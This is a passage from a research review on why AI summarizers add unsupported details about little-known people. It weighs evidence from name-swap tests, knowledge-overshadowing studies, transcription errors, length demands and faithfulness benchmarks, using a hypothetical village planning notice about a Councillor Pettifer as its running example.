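The main objection to the second view is that the tests behind it supply the fact in question, as Kandpal and colleagues' Wikipedia passages did. Du and colleagues' texts give the capital, and the CNN article identifies Biden as president. The notice from Little Aldersby doesn't give Pettifer's first name, so its persuasion score, as Du and colleagues define it, should be close to zero for a question about that name. Even a model that would accept any first name it read won't find one in the notice, and may take one from its training instead.

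Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested a similar idea. They gave Pythia models an unfinished sentence such as "Allan Peiper was born in", sometimes preceded by other information about the person, and removed anything that gave away the answer. In some versions they replaced the name with an invented one. A person who didn't know where Peiper was born could finish the sentence truthfully with "his hometown" or "a region in his country". The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should be as informative as necessary but assert only what they know.

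The models' internal activity distinguished real names from invented ones, with scores above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. The models still completed the sentences with specific places for both, so the birthplaces they gave invented people were made up. When Srinivas and colleagues compared the probabilities of a correct vague ending and a wrong specific one, the larger models favoured the specific one. More background text before the sentence strengthened this preference, even though the text didn't contain the answer. This is worrying for long transcripts, which can contain a great deal about a speaker but lack the one detail a summary would normally include.

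Pythia models have had no assistant training, so they lack the default that Anthropic found in Claude. An unfinished sentence, like a closed-book question, also calls for an answer in a way that a summary doesn't. The experiment is good evidence that ignorance alone doesn't keep a model from supplying such details, but it doesn't measure how often a current chat model would add them to a summary.

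Tighidet and colleagues come closer with newer models, because some of their questions ask for information that the document doesn't contain, and the right response is to say so. On the questions of this type that involved reasoning, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct did 4.2 points better when the names were invented, as the second view predicts. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a related model trained to reason at length before answering, did 5.5 points worse. For GPT-OSS-20B the difference was 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. An unfamiliar subject therefore seems to make some models more likely to say that the information is missing and others less likely, and the effect is modest either way.

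## The view that familiar names and patterns replace unfamiliar facts

The third view is that a model's writing about an unfamiliar subject is shaped by similar things in its training text, even when the result differs from the document. The training text may never mention Councillor Pettifer, but it covers thousands of councillors and planning disputes, and an unknown person's name, town and role each resemble something in it. The first two views treat prior knowledge only as a set of facts about the subject, which a model either has or lacks.

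A model sometimes substitutes details of a well-known person, as when it gives a Councillor Blair the first name "Tony". It can also follow a general pattern and describe a person with a Korean-sounding name as Korean. Patterns matter more for local news, because they can affect people the model has never read about.

### Swapping the name and keeping the text

Ladhak and colleagues provided the main evidence with a name substitution test, which changes only a name in a document and checks how the output changes. They collected the opening paragraphs of over 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, covering fifteen nationalities, and gave the subjects the names of people from other countries. Every paragraph still stated the subject's original nationality after the swap.

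One paragraph describes Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who won the French 100 metres title five times. When the researchers renamed him Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The paragraph mentions neither Japan nor his parents. The summary that described the French writer Jung Lee as South Korean is a weaker example, because that article mentions "the tradition of Confucian culture", which could suggest Korea even without the name.

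The researchers counted how often a summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. Both summarizers had been trained on BBC articles and their summaries. The last column shows how often BART, before that training, completed "[Name] is a citizen of …" with the right country when given no article.

| Origin of the new name | BART, wrong nationality | PEGASUS, wrong nationality | BART, country guessed from name alone |
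|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% |
| European | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% |
| African | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% |
| American (North and South) | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% |

PEGASUS made fewer of these errors largely because it copied more, taking an average of about eight and a half tokens in a row from the article, compared with BART's two. It still did worst on Asian names. For both models, the better the base model recognized a country's names, the more often that country was wrongly inserted, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that language may be part of the reason. Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese names each point to one country, whereas Swahili is a national language in both Kenya and Tanzania.

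The effect of a name also depended on the rest of the article. BART's summary called the person French 5 percent of the time when a French name appeared in an American's biography, but 51 percent of the time when one appeared in a Japanese person's biography. So BART tended to follow the name rather than the text when the two were an unusual combination.

Different training changed how many errors BART made but hardly changed whom they affected. Training it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or from the *New York Times*, reduced the errors, but the correlation with the base model's guesses remained above 0.9. Training small added modules while keeping the original parameters fixed cut the overall rate from 12.9 to 6.7 percent, but Asian names again had the highest rate.

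### Names with no biography behind them

All those names belonged to people with Wikipedia pages. BART could have learned in training that a particular Naoki Tsukahara is Japanese, in which case the result would be weak evidence about little-known people, such as a parish councillor. Ladhak and colleagues therefore repeated the test with names from a list that did not come from Wikipedia. This is the most important part of the study for this report, because the model had little to go on except how the name looked.

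The paper gives rates for the second set of names in four countries. The first column of figures averages the paper's results for the Wikipedia names over the other thirteen countries whose biographies received those names.

| Origin of the new name | Names from Wikipedia | Names from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 33% | 32% |
| China | 16% | 26% |
| Germany | 12% | 4% |
| France | 18% | 2% |

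For Vietnamese and Chinese names, the errors were just as likely when the person was unknown as when the person was famous. For German and French names, most of the errors disappeared when the person was unknown. This fits the second view and suggests that BART had partly been remembering the individuals. The comparison is rough, because the two lists may also differ in how typical their names are, but it indicates that obscurity protected only some people from this error.

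In the test, BART got the person's nationality wrong even though the document gave it. This also weakens the second view's claim that a model with no facts about a person will at least repeat what the document says. The experiment didn't test documents that omit nationality, as village notices almost always do. If a summary of such a notice called an objector named Nguyen "a Vietnamese resident", the nationality would be unsupported.

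### The same test on later models

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) reran the nationality test in *AdvSumm*, which presents a method for reducing such errors. The method alters the model's internal representation of an article in the way that most damages the summary, then trains the model to write the correct summary anyway. This cut BART's error rate for Asian names from 13.4 to 4.4 percent, but it also lowered ROUGE-1, a score for word overlap with a human-written summary, from 43.5 to 40.0.

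Gupta and colleagues' unmodified BART made half as many errors on Asian names as Ladhak and colleagues' version, although both had trained on the same BBC collection. The exact percentages therefore depend on details of training and scoring, but the error rate was again highest for Asian names and second highest for European names. Flan-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, got only 2.4 percent of Asian names wrong and 0.8 percent of names overall. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the instruction training, though Flan-T5 differs from BART in other ways too. Chatbots have much more of this training, so the 27 percent figure is probably far too high for them, but neither study tested a chatbot.

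*Bias in the Tails* (2026), a newer name substitution test using résumé summaries, reports that changing only the applicant's name altered how favourably a model described the same career. The differences between demographic groups vanished on average, but some individual résumés received quite different scores. An average can therefore hide the effect of a name on one person's summary. Because the test concerned tone and judgement, it doesn't show whether the summaries contained new facts.

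The best evidence on current models comes from tests with images. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whether satellite images showed buildings damaged by disaster. Some requests first named either the true location, where a disaster had happened at some time, or a control place with no well-known disaster.

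| Place named in the request | Damage reported where there was none | Real damage reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The site of a disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A control place | 2.5% | 54.5% |

For example, a model shown a picture of the port of Beirut from before the 2020 explosion correctly reported no damage, but it reported damage when the request named the port. The effect was larger for disasters the models knew more about, and it disappeared in open-weight models, whose parameters are public, when they didn't recognize the disaster. The rate of false reports was 3.6 percent when the request named the place and date of an unrecognized disaster, 5.9 percent when it named neither, and 23.7 percent when it gave the places and dates of famous disasters for the same images.

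A model should therefore rarely add disasters from its training text to a summary about a village that has no history there. The control places suggest a different risk, because models missed real damage more often when the place sounded ordinary. If the same happens in summaries, a model could make an unusual event in Little Aldersby sound routine, but nobody has tested that.

Chen and colleagues also found signs that models apply a familiar place's reputation to a place they can't identify. They asked models to guess where 204 images of undamaged housing came from and, in separate requests that named no place, whether the images showed damage. When open-weight models wrongly placed a scene from a peaceful country in one affected by conflict, they named Ukraine 58 percent of the time, even for some images from Canada. For scenes from peaceful countries, these models reported damage in 19.3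 percent of cases where they guessed a conflict-affected country and 6.9 percent where they didn't. The correlation persisted after the researchers allowed for features such as a dry climate, but something else in the images could have prompted both answers.

### Restored names and supplied first names

While testing for gender bias, Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, found that summaries could include famous people's names that had been removed from the source articles. They made 20 versions of each of 683 news articles, replacing first names, pronouns and titles but keeping surnames. An article about the East German leader Erich Honecker, for example, might now call him "Linda Honecker". Llama-2 13B, an open chat model, wrote "Erich Honecker" 74 times in summaries of articles that didn't contain that name.

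Models also supplied first names when the article gave only a surname, as BART did for Juncker. When Steen and Markert checked Llama-2's invented names by hand, they found that most came from one of these two habits. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, invented 285 names that the researchers could classify as male or female, or about two per 100 summaries. Most were the names of world leaders and other prominent men in the news when the articles appeared.

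This habit depends on a famous namesake, and "Pettifer" has no obvious one. The risk is higher for a councillor who shares a surname with a prime minister, or a village that shares its name with a larger town. This confusion between places also occurs in published automated news.

BART and PEGASUS also made errors unrelated to the people in the article, crediting the text to journalists who regularly wrote for the outlets they had trained on. BART named the BBC contributor Farai Sevenzo 352 times, often in a stock sentence introducing a series of letters from journalists. It also called women "the first woman" or "first female" holder of a post 23 times, and used the equivalent phrase for a man once. It once described a Melissa Levin as her company's first female executive, which the article didn't say. A model could make the same addition about any woman newly appointed as a parish clerk,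 since it depends on how news stories usually describe women's appointments and not on who the woman is.

Newer models can still confuse a stranger with a celebrity when the names are similar. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 took a slightly altered famous name to mean the famous person 66 percent of the time. Treating a near match as a misspelling is often sensible, since someone who types "Barrack Obama" probably means the former president, but it is a mistake when a real resident has the similar name. The model claimed to know only 3 to 5 percent of the control names, which suggests that a model will seldom take "Pettifer" for someone it knows.

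There is also evidence against a general shift towards familiar kinds of name. *NameBERT* (2026) examined GPT-4o's answers to 1,041 closed-book questions about people's names, about a third of which the model answered correctly. Its wrong answers had roughly the same mix of national origins as the correct ones, so it wasn't replacing Japanese names with English ones on any large scale. However, the mix would look the same if the model replaced obscure Japanese names with famous Japanese ones.

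### Knowledge overshadowing

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give a more general account of how common facts displace rare ones, an effect they call overshadowing. When they asked a model to name a famous singer in North Korea, it named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. The words "North Korea" and "famous" appear with Kim so often in the training text that the word "singer" had too little influence on the answer.

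To measure it, they consider two groups of training statements that share most of their wording, $X$. Statements in the common group add a detail $x_a$ and have the answer $Y_a$. Statements in the rare group add a different detail $x_b$ and have the answer $Y_b$. Overshadowing occurs when the model sees the rare detail but gives the common answer. The relative error rate is

$$R = \frac{p(Y_a \mid X, x_b)}{p(Y_a \mid X, x_a)}$$

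As an invented example, suppose a model answers "Kim Jong Un" 90 percent of the time when asked for a famous politician in North Korea and 45 percent of the time when asked for a singer. $R$ would be 0.5, because the model names Kim half as often when the occupation is wrong.

Two ratios describe how strongly the common answer competes. If the common group has $m$ statements and the rare group has $n$, the relative popularity is $P = m/n$. The relative length compares the whole prompt with the detail that should decide the answer:

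$$L = \frac{\text{length of } X + \text{length of } x_b}{\text{length of } x_b}$$

"A famous singer in North Korea is" has six shared words and one deciding word, so $L = (6+1)/1 = 7$. Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, changing one quantity at a time. They found that $R$ rose with the logarithm of popularity, of length and of the model's size, $S$:

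$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \quad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \quad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The other symbols are constants the researchers fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, raising the popularity ratio from 2 to 20 adds as much error as raising it from 5 to 50. Formulas fitted to the artificial data also predicted the error rates of models the team then trained on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8 percent.

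This study did not test summarization. Its models learned both the common and the rare statements in training, whereas a model summarizing the notice reads about the vote in Little Aldersby only there. One of the paper's examples is closer to summarization because the prompt contains the deciding fact. When a short prompt asked about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o put the chance of finding it alive at 0 percent. When a longer prompt described the box's contents in more detail, the model answered 50 percent, as in the original thought experiment, although the prompt still said that the cat was dead.

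The notice from Little Aldersby is similar. Most of its 70 words could belong to any planning decision, but the word "object" reverses the meaning of the vote. Treating that word as the deciding detail gives $L = 70$, although the formula was never meant for whole documents. Overshadowing would then be one explanation for a summary saying that the committee approved the conversion. In *HALoGEN*, misreadings of the source made up 83 percent of the errors in summaries by the more capable models, and outside facts made up 17 percent. The study didn't establish how many of the misreadings followed a familiar pattern, so the 17 percent may understate the influence of prior knowledge.

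The claim about model size is less certain than the claim about popularity. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tracked models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through repeated training passes over artificial data. Overshadowing began earlier in larger models but also ended sooner, because those models learned the rare statements faster. Whether a larger model does worse could therefore depend on when training stops. In real training text, a rare fact may appear only once or twice, which gives a model much less chance to recover from overshadowing.

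Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, observed something similar within a single answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a prompt in which the word "river" showed that "bank" meant a riverbank. As the model processed the prompt, its internal activity most resembled concepts related to rivers at first and finance later, and it ended up favouring the wrong answer.

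A strong pattern can also make a model less likely to answer "I don't know." Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and varied how strongly their surnames were linked to attributes such as birthplace. They trained small models to answer questions about known people and to reply "I don't know" about unknown ones. The stronger the link, the less often the models gave that reply, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million. This result complicates the known-name mechanism described by Anthropic, because an unknown person's surname can prompt an answer even when the full name is new to the model.

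### Names that change before the summary begins

A model that summarizes a school-board meeting usually works from a transcript, often one produced by speech recognition software. This software also favours familiar words. It has to choose a spelling for each sound, and it can replace a rare name with a common one before the summarizer receives the transcript.

*Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech* (2025) describes a recorded lecture in which two recognition systems turned the surname "Lorenz" into "lawrence". A language model restored the right name when it revised the transcript. The lecture was about ethology, the study of animal behaviour, which Konrad Lorenz helped to found, so the surrounding words offered a strong clue. The minutes of a parish meeting would offer no such clue to an unfamiliar surname such as "Pettifer".

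Transcription can distort local place names more. A system in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) transcribed the British place name "Eccleshill" as "a cool little". Errors affected about 10 percent of the content of that study's transcripts, and 59 percent of those errors replaced one word with another. A reader may notice that "a cool little" makes no sense but miss an error like "Lawrence" because it looks normal.

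Word error rate, the usual accuracy score, is the share of words a system gets wrong. It hides errors in names because it counts a surname no more heavily than "the". In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), every system got names wrong more often than other words in English dictation, by up to 9.7 percentage points. But names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so even the largest gap added just 0.2 points to that system's word error rate. In quiet recordings, no system's gap was clearly above zero. That result may not apply to a public meeting in a village hall, which is seldom quiet, or to a name like Pettifer, which is much less common than the names tested, such as Maria and Notion.

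Names also account for a large share of the mistakes that matter. *OSynth* (2026), which tests how well systems understand meetings, found that names, numbers and technical terms made up about two thirds of the transcription errors it examined. *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025) reports that, in its researchers' experience with Swiss German, most of the remaining errors that make transcripts harder to understand are in names. In an *OSynth* example, the system corrected a wrong name in a meeting's task list to Darren Okafor once it could match his voice to a registered speaker. But few members of the public who speak at a school-board meeting will have registered their voices.

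If a transcript wrongly gives a name as "Lawrence", even a faithful summary will repeat the error. The summary may also make the error worse, because the model has more facts and patterns to draw on for a more familiar name.

*Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compares a language model's lists of speakers at real local meetings with lists made by research assistants. The meeting transcripts often had partial or misspelled names. Of the surnames the model listed, 78 percent were also on the assistants' lists, and the model found 84 percent of the surnames the assistants had identified. Most of its errors attached one speaker's name to another's words, and few involved made-up names.

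## The view that thin sources and length demands are to blame

The fourth view is that a model adds unsupported details when a request calls for more than the document contains. Someone who asks for a 150-word news story based on the notice from Little Aldersby wants one twice as long as the notice, and probably expects it to include a reason for the objection, which the notice doesn't give. On this view, the subject's fame hardly matters. A model asked for 150 words about a two-line palace statement has the same problem.

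### Short sources and incomplete ones

Whether a document says enough depends on what the reader asks for, not just on its length.

| | The document covers the request | The document doesn't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| **Short source** | One sentence about the Little Aldersby notice | A 150-word story based on the notice |
| **Long source** | The main decisions in a school-board transcript | The full name of a parent who gave only a surname |

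The fourth view predicts more unsupported additions only in the right-hand column. An extreme case would be a program that has to write a sports report from little more than the final score.

This view is about how many details a model adds, while the first view is about what share of them are true. The two effects multiply in the earlier formula, $f = a(1-t)$, where an excessive request raises $a$, the number of additions, and an obscure subject lowers $t$, the share that is true. Suppose excessive requests triple the additions from 10 to 30 per 100 summaries. With the same illustrative values of $t$, fabrications would rise from 4 to 12 for famous subjects and from 9.5 to 28.5 for obscure ones. The gap would triple even though additions tripled for both groups.

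### Summaries of topics the documents never discuss

The main evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, who gave models sets of two to ten artificial documents, each about 750 words long. Some were news articles on subjects such as Tesla and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and others were everyday conversations, such as a doctor's appointment. In 250 cases, the researchers asked for a summary of a subtopic that fitted the general theme but was not discussed in any of the documents. They told the models twice in the prompt to write "No insights found" if they found nothing relevant.

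The models often wrote a summary anyway. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in up to 79 percent of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44 percent. Even Llama 3.1 70B, the most cautious of the five models, did so in about 29 percent of the news cases. The news results suggest that the problem also occurs with well-known subjects, since the models had surely read about Tesla in training. In ordinary use, people who ask for a summary also seldom tell the model that it may write nothing.

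It is less clear how much of this text was false. The researchers checked over 700 statements by hand, but these came from summaries of subtopics that the documents did discuss. Most of the errors were generic, repetitive or off-topic statements. In the news summaries, 9 to 37 percent of errors, depending on the model, subtly misrepresented a detail, and at most 9 percent were outright contradictions or unsupported additions (none for GPT-4o). If models behave similarly when a subtopic is missing, many of the unwanted summaries would be irrelevant but not false.

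All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on current ones. *CARPAS* (Tian, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest later experiment, which tested Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. The researchers gave the models transcripts of company earnings calls and Covid-19 press conferences, with lists of topics to summarize. Some topics did not appear in the transcripts, and the models had to correct each list before writing. The models tended to include too many topics. When told how many to include, they usually complied even if their own estimate was different.

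On the artificial earnings calls, GPT-4o's summaries scored 62.7 out of 100 for similarity to reference summaries. The score rose to 71.5 when a separately trained program estimated the number of topics, but fell to 56.3 when GPT-4o made the estimate itself. GPT-4o was apparently a poor judge of how much there was to summarize. The scores don't show whether the transcripts supported the extra topics, so they only partly test the fourth view.

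A question can also assume information that a document lacks. *FECT* (2025), which examines errors in AI analysis of customer calls, describes a model that was asked what a customer had called about. The transcript contained only a voicemail, but the model answered that the call was about "the management system". A newsroom could cause the same error with a template that includes a field for the reason behind every planning decision. The Little Aldersby notice contains no reason, so a model might invent one, such as parking.

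Supplying some text may even make a model less likely to decline to answer when it lacks the information. In question-answering tests in *Sufficient Context* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer in 100 percent of cases when it received only the question, but in 18.6 percent when it also received text. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, falling from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. The paper suggests that any text can make a model more confident. If so, a notice that names Pettifer might lead a model to add details that it wouldn't have given in answer to a closed-book question.

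### Filling a word limit

Length limits can encourage padding even when the document covers the topic. In an early version of their experiment, Belem and colleagues told models to write no more than 300 words. The reference summaries were shorter than that, especially for small sets of documents, but most of the models treated the limit as a target and wrote close to 300 words, exceeding the references by up to 200. When the researchers asked only for a "concise and clear" summary, the output shrank by 50 to 150 words. They suggest that the extra words could also increase errors, but do not report this as a finding.

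In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how length affects accuracy when a model has no source documents. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, then checked each fact against Wikipedia and Google results. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the 500-word biographies contained eight to nine times as many errors as the 100-word ones.

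The researchers tested three possible causes:

- An early mistake might lead to later ones. But when they put a false fact in the first sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before.
- A long answer might distract the model. But a section on a person's career was about 92.5 percent correct whether 100 or 400 words came before it.
- The model might run out of facts it knows well. In support of this, 400 words on a single topic, such as early life, were less accurate than 200 words on each of two topics. For early life and career, the figures were 86.0 and 88.3 percent.

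Zhao and colleagues conclude that the third cause, which they call "facts exhaustion", explains most of the decline. One of their examples fits this explanation badly. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gave February 2010 as the date he became a chief justice, but the 200-word version wrongly gave 2009. The model hadn't run out of facts about the appointment, because it had given a different date in the shorter version.

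A summary takes its facts from the document, and the Little Aldersby notice has only about a dozen. A model asked for 300 words would soon use them all. It could then repeat itself, explain in general terms what a parish council does, or add details about the meeting that aren't in the notice. Only the added details would be a risk to Pettifer, and the hand check by Belem and colleagues suggests that repetition and generalities are more common. Newsroom trials with short and long summaries of council meetings are closer to this situation than biographies are.

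### Errors near the end of long summaries

If models pad their summaries when they run out of material, errors should cluster near the end. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that errors often do cluster there. They tested GPT-4o mini and three small open models on documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The short summaries were 100 to 200 words, and the long ones were up to 30 percent of the document's length.

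To score a sentence, the researchers split it into $N$ separate facts, $a_1$ to $a_N$. A program then estimated how strongly each sentence $d$ in the document $D$ supports each fact, and the best match counted:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{d \in D}\,\text{support}(a_j, d)$$

They divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part. These are the results for long summaries of 7,000-token Wikipedia texts:

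| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Llama's pattern was typical. Every model except Mistral also scored lower towards the end of short summaries, but the decline was steeper in long ones. Mistral had no consistent pattern, though the last fifth of its summaries scored lowest when the document had 8,000 tokens.

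These results support the claim that long summaries are risky, but they provide little evidence about thin sources. A 7,000-token document contains more than enough facts for a summary less than a third as long, so Llama shouldn't have run out of material. Yang and colleagues propose a different cause. As Llama wrote, its internal weighting shifted from the document towards the text it had already produced, while Mistral's stayed more even. This fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that earlier text made no difference to accuracy, although GPT-4o had no source document in that experiment.

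The scoring method may also exaggerate the decline. Because it compares each fact with a single source sentence, it can give a low score to a correct statement that combines several sentences. Summaries often end with such statements, and Belem and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to end with a general lesson. However, under the same scoring, human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles scored lower in the middle and recovered at the end, so a drop isn't inevitable. The score for the last fifth of Llama's summaries also rose from 0.64 to 0.75 when it summarized the document in pieces and then merged the results.

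### Training on summaries with missing facts

As the tests of PEGASUS suggested, a model can learn to add details if it is trained on summaries that contain facts their sources lack. Many summaries in XSum, the collection of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues used, contain such facts because XSum takes each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source. BBC articles often give a person's full name and title in the opening sentence and use a shorter form afterwards. That may be why the article about Juncker, without its first sentence, mentioned only "Mr Juncker".

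During this kind of training, the model adjusts its parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the example summary and $c$ is the source. In the formula, a first name missing from the source counts like any other word. Suppose 100 training articles give only a councillor's surname, 80 of their summaries add a first name, and nothing in the articles distinguishes those 80 from the rest. The loss is lowest if the model adds a first name in such cases 80 percent of the time. The model can't learn the right name for a councillor who never appears in the training examples, so it learns to supply a plausible one.

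Summaries in XSum included names missing from their articles much more often than summaries in other collections. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) cites an earlier attempt to remove summaries with names or other specifics that their articles lacked. About 66 percent of XSum remained, compared with 99 percent of the CNN and Daily Mail collection. *FEQA* (2020) found that two models trained on XSum made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences, while models trained on the CNN and Daily Mail articles were far more faithful. Missing facts may not explain the whole difference, because XSum summaries also reword their sources more, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes.

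*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* studied a collection with even larger gaps between summaries and sources. Its examples paired doctors' accounts of hospital stays with the notes that staff had written before the patient left. Only 60 percent of the drugs, diagnoses, tests and treatments in the accounts appeared in the notes. One account said that a patient took two cough medicines, while the notes mentioned only a cough. Another said that staff removed a chest tube "without complications", but the notes recorded only the removal. "Without complications" is a routine addition, like "unanimously" in a summary of a committee vote.

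By the study's criteria, the notes did not support 59 percent of the sentences in the accounts. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers also rejected sentences whose wording differed a lot from the notes. If all the sentences rejected for wording alone were supported, the figure would be about 50 percent. The researchers trained a program to rewrite unsupported sentences so that they matched the notes. Summarizers trained on the rewritten accounts were more faithful and more informative than those trained on the originals. This is good evidence that mismatches between sources and example summaries cause summarizers to add unsupported claims.

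The hospital notes averaged more than 7,500 tokens per patient, about 20 times as long as the accounts. But they were incomplete because the doctors knew things that nobody had written down.

Current chatbots learn from much more than pairs of documents and summaries, so the flaws in XSum probably affect them less. But a newsroom could recreate the problem by training a model on its own archive, with council papers as the sources and published stories as the summaries. A reporter who phoned the clerk might have learned Pettifer's first name and the reason for the objection, and put both in the story. The model would learn to include such details even when the council papers don't contain them.

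### Long sources cause errors too

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that models did worse with longer sources, which suggests that short sources are not the main problem. The study compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of its datasets pairs research papers with news articles written for the public. The researchers divided the papers into three groups by length and had the models score the summaries from 1 to 5, excluding each model's scores for its own work.

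| Length of the paper | Human lead in faithfulness | Human lead in informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Middle third | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Longest third | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The human lead over models in faithfulness more than doubled from the shortest papers to the longest. Liu and colleagues suggest that people can pick out material from different parts of a long paper, while models tend to miss material in the middle.

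However, it is unclear what the faithfulness scores measured. When the researchers checked individual claims in this dataset against the papers alone, the papers supported 69 percent of the human writers' claims and 72 to 75 percent of the claims from each of the five models. The human writers had added background for general readers, and their score recovered when the check also allowed evidence from the web. The judges may have rewarded additions that were true but not supported by the source. On the other four datasets, human summaries led by about 6 points even when only the source counted as evidence.

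Two of the other studies found that source length had little effect on overall faithfulness. Yang and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.3 percent with 1,000-token documents and 86.8 percent with 8,000-token ones, with no steady trend in between. In Belem and colleagues' main experiment, error rates changed little for most models as the number of documents rose from two to ten. But the models became more likely to summarize a missing subtopic with more documents, even though the extra text contained nothing about it.

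These findings are evidence against blaming short documents in general, but weaker evidence against blaming missing information. They also don't cover anything as short as a village notice, since even the shortest research papers are many times longer. Long and short sources may cause different errors. A model can lose track of a vote in the middle of a three-hour transcript. It is unlikely to do that with a 70-word notice, but the notice contains far less material for a summary. A single faithfulness score would combine misreadings of long sources with additions to short ones.

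## Whether fabrication has been shown to rise when the source is supplied

No known study has directly tested any of the four views on current models. Such a test would involve giving a model documents that differ only in how well known their subjects are, then counting the unsupported additions in its summaries.

The closest experiments each lack part of a direct test. PhantomBench measured fabrication but supplied no documents. Cheang and colleagues used only articles about prominent politicians and offices. Ladhak and colleagues changed only the names in supplied biographies, but the errors they counted were wrong nationalities where the text gave the right one, and their models are now old. MemoReason compared real and invented names in newer models, but had them answer questions instead of writing summaries.

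### Other near misses

Researchers are still swapping names in supplied texts, mostly to study question answering. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) created the 99,094 examples in *Faithfulness-QA* by taking passages from two established question collections and replacing the name that answers each question with another of the same type. They want to use the examples to train models to follow a passage when it conflicts with what the models learned in earlier training. But the replacement name is always in the passage, so the examples don't show what a model does when a detail is missing.

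*A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (2026) studies systems that look up documents before answering. It compares summaries of original documents with summaries of versions stripped of names, dates and other identifying details. The comparison measures how useful the summaries remain, not how many details the model added.

Some other results are consistent with the first view but could have other explanations. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrote unfaithful summaries of 17 percent of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 25 percent of XSum articles and 30 percent of the conversations in SAMSum. Linguists made up the messenger-style chats in SAMSum for research, so a model has no background information about the people in them. *GUMsley* (2024) found that an older summarizer, BRIO, invented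 many names when summarizing fiction, while models generally did well on news and biographies. Besides having less famous characters, chats and stories can be harder to follow than news, and models have probably been trained on fewer summaries of them.

### Error rates for ordinary summaries

Ding and colleagues provide some of the most detailed recent figures, because people checked every sentence. Their benchmark, VeriGray, contains 412 summaries totaling 2,044 sentences. Although the models were prompted to rely solely on the passage, only 74 percent of sentences were faithful. About 15 percent were unfaithful, and another 9 percent were Out-Dependent, meaning that annotators could confirm them only with outside knowledge.

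GPT-5's 6 percent rate of unfaithful sentences understates how much it added, because the annotators put another 16 percent of its sentences in the uncertain categories, mostly Out-Dependent. Judged by the source alone, up to 22 percent of its sentences had a problem.

Whether a sentence falls into that middle category depends partly on how famous its subject is. One summary dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the article said only that it was the prize's 46th year. Annotators could look up that date, but if no website gave the date of the 46th Little Aldersby flower show, they would have to label even a correct one Fabricated. If GPT-5 added as much about obscure subjects as about famous ones, and nobody could confirm any of it, its measured rate of unfaithful sentences could rise from 6 to 22 percent. The true increase would probably be smaller, since there are fewer facts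 about a village for a model to add.

Public leaderboards cover more models but rely on automatic checks. The best known is run by Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations. In its latest version, each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles. Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. When this version launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 are more capable models, but all three had rates above 10 percent.

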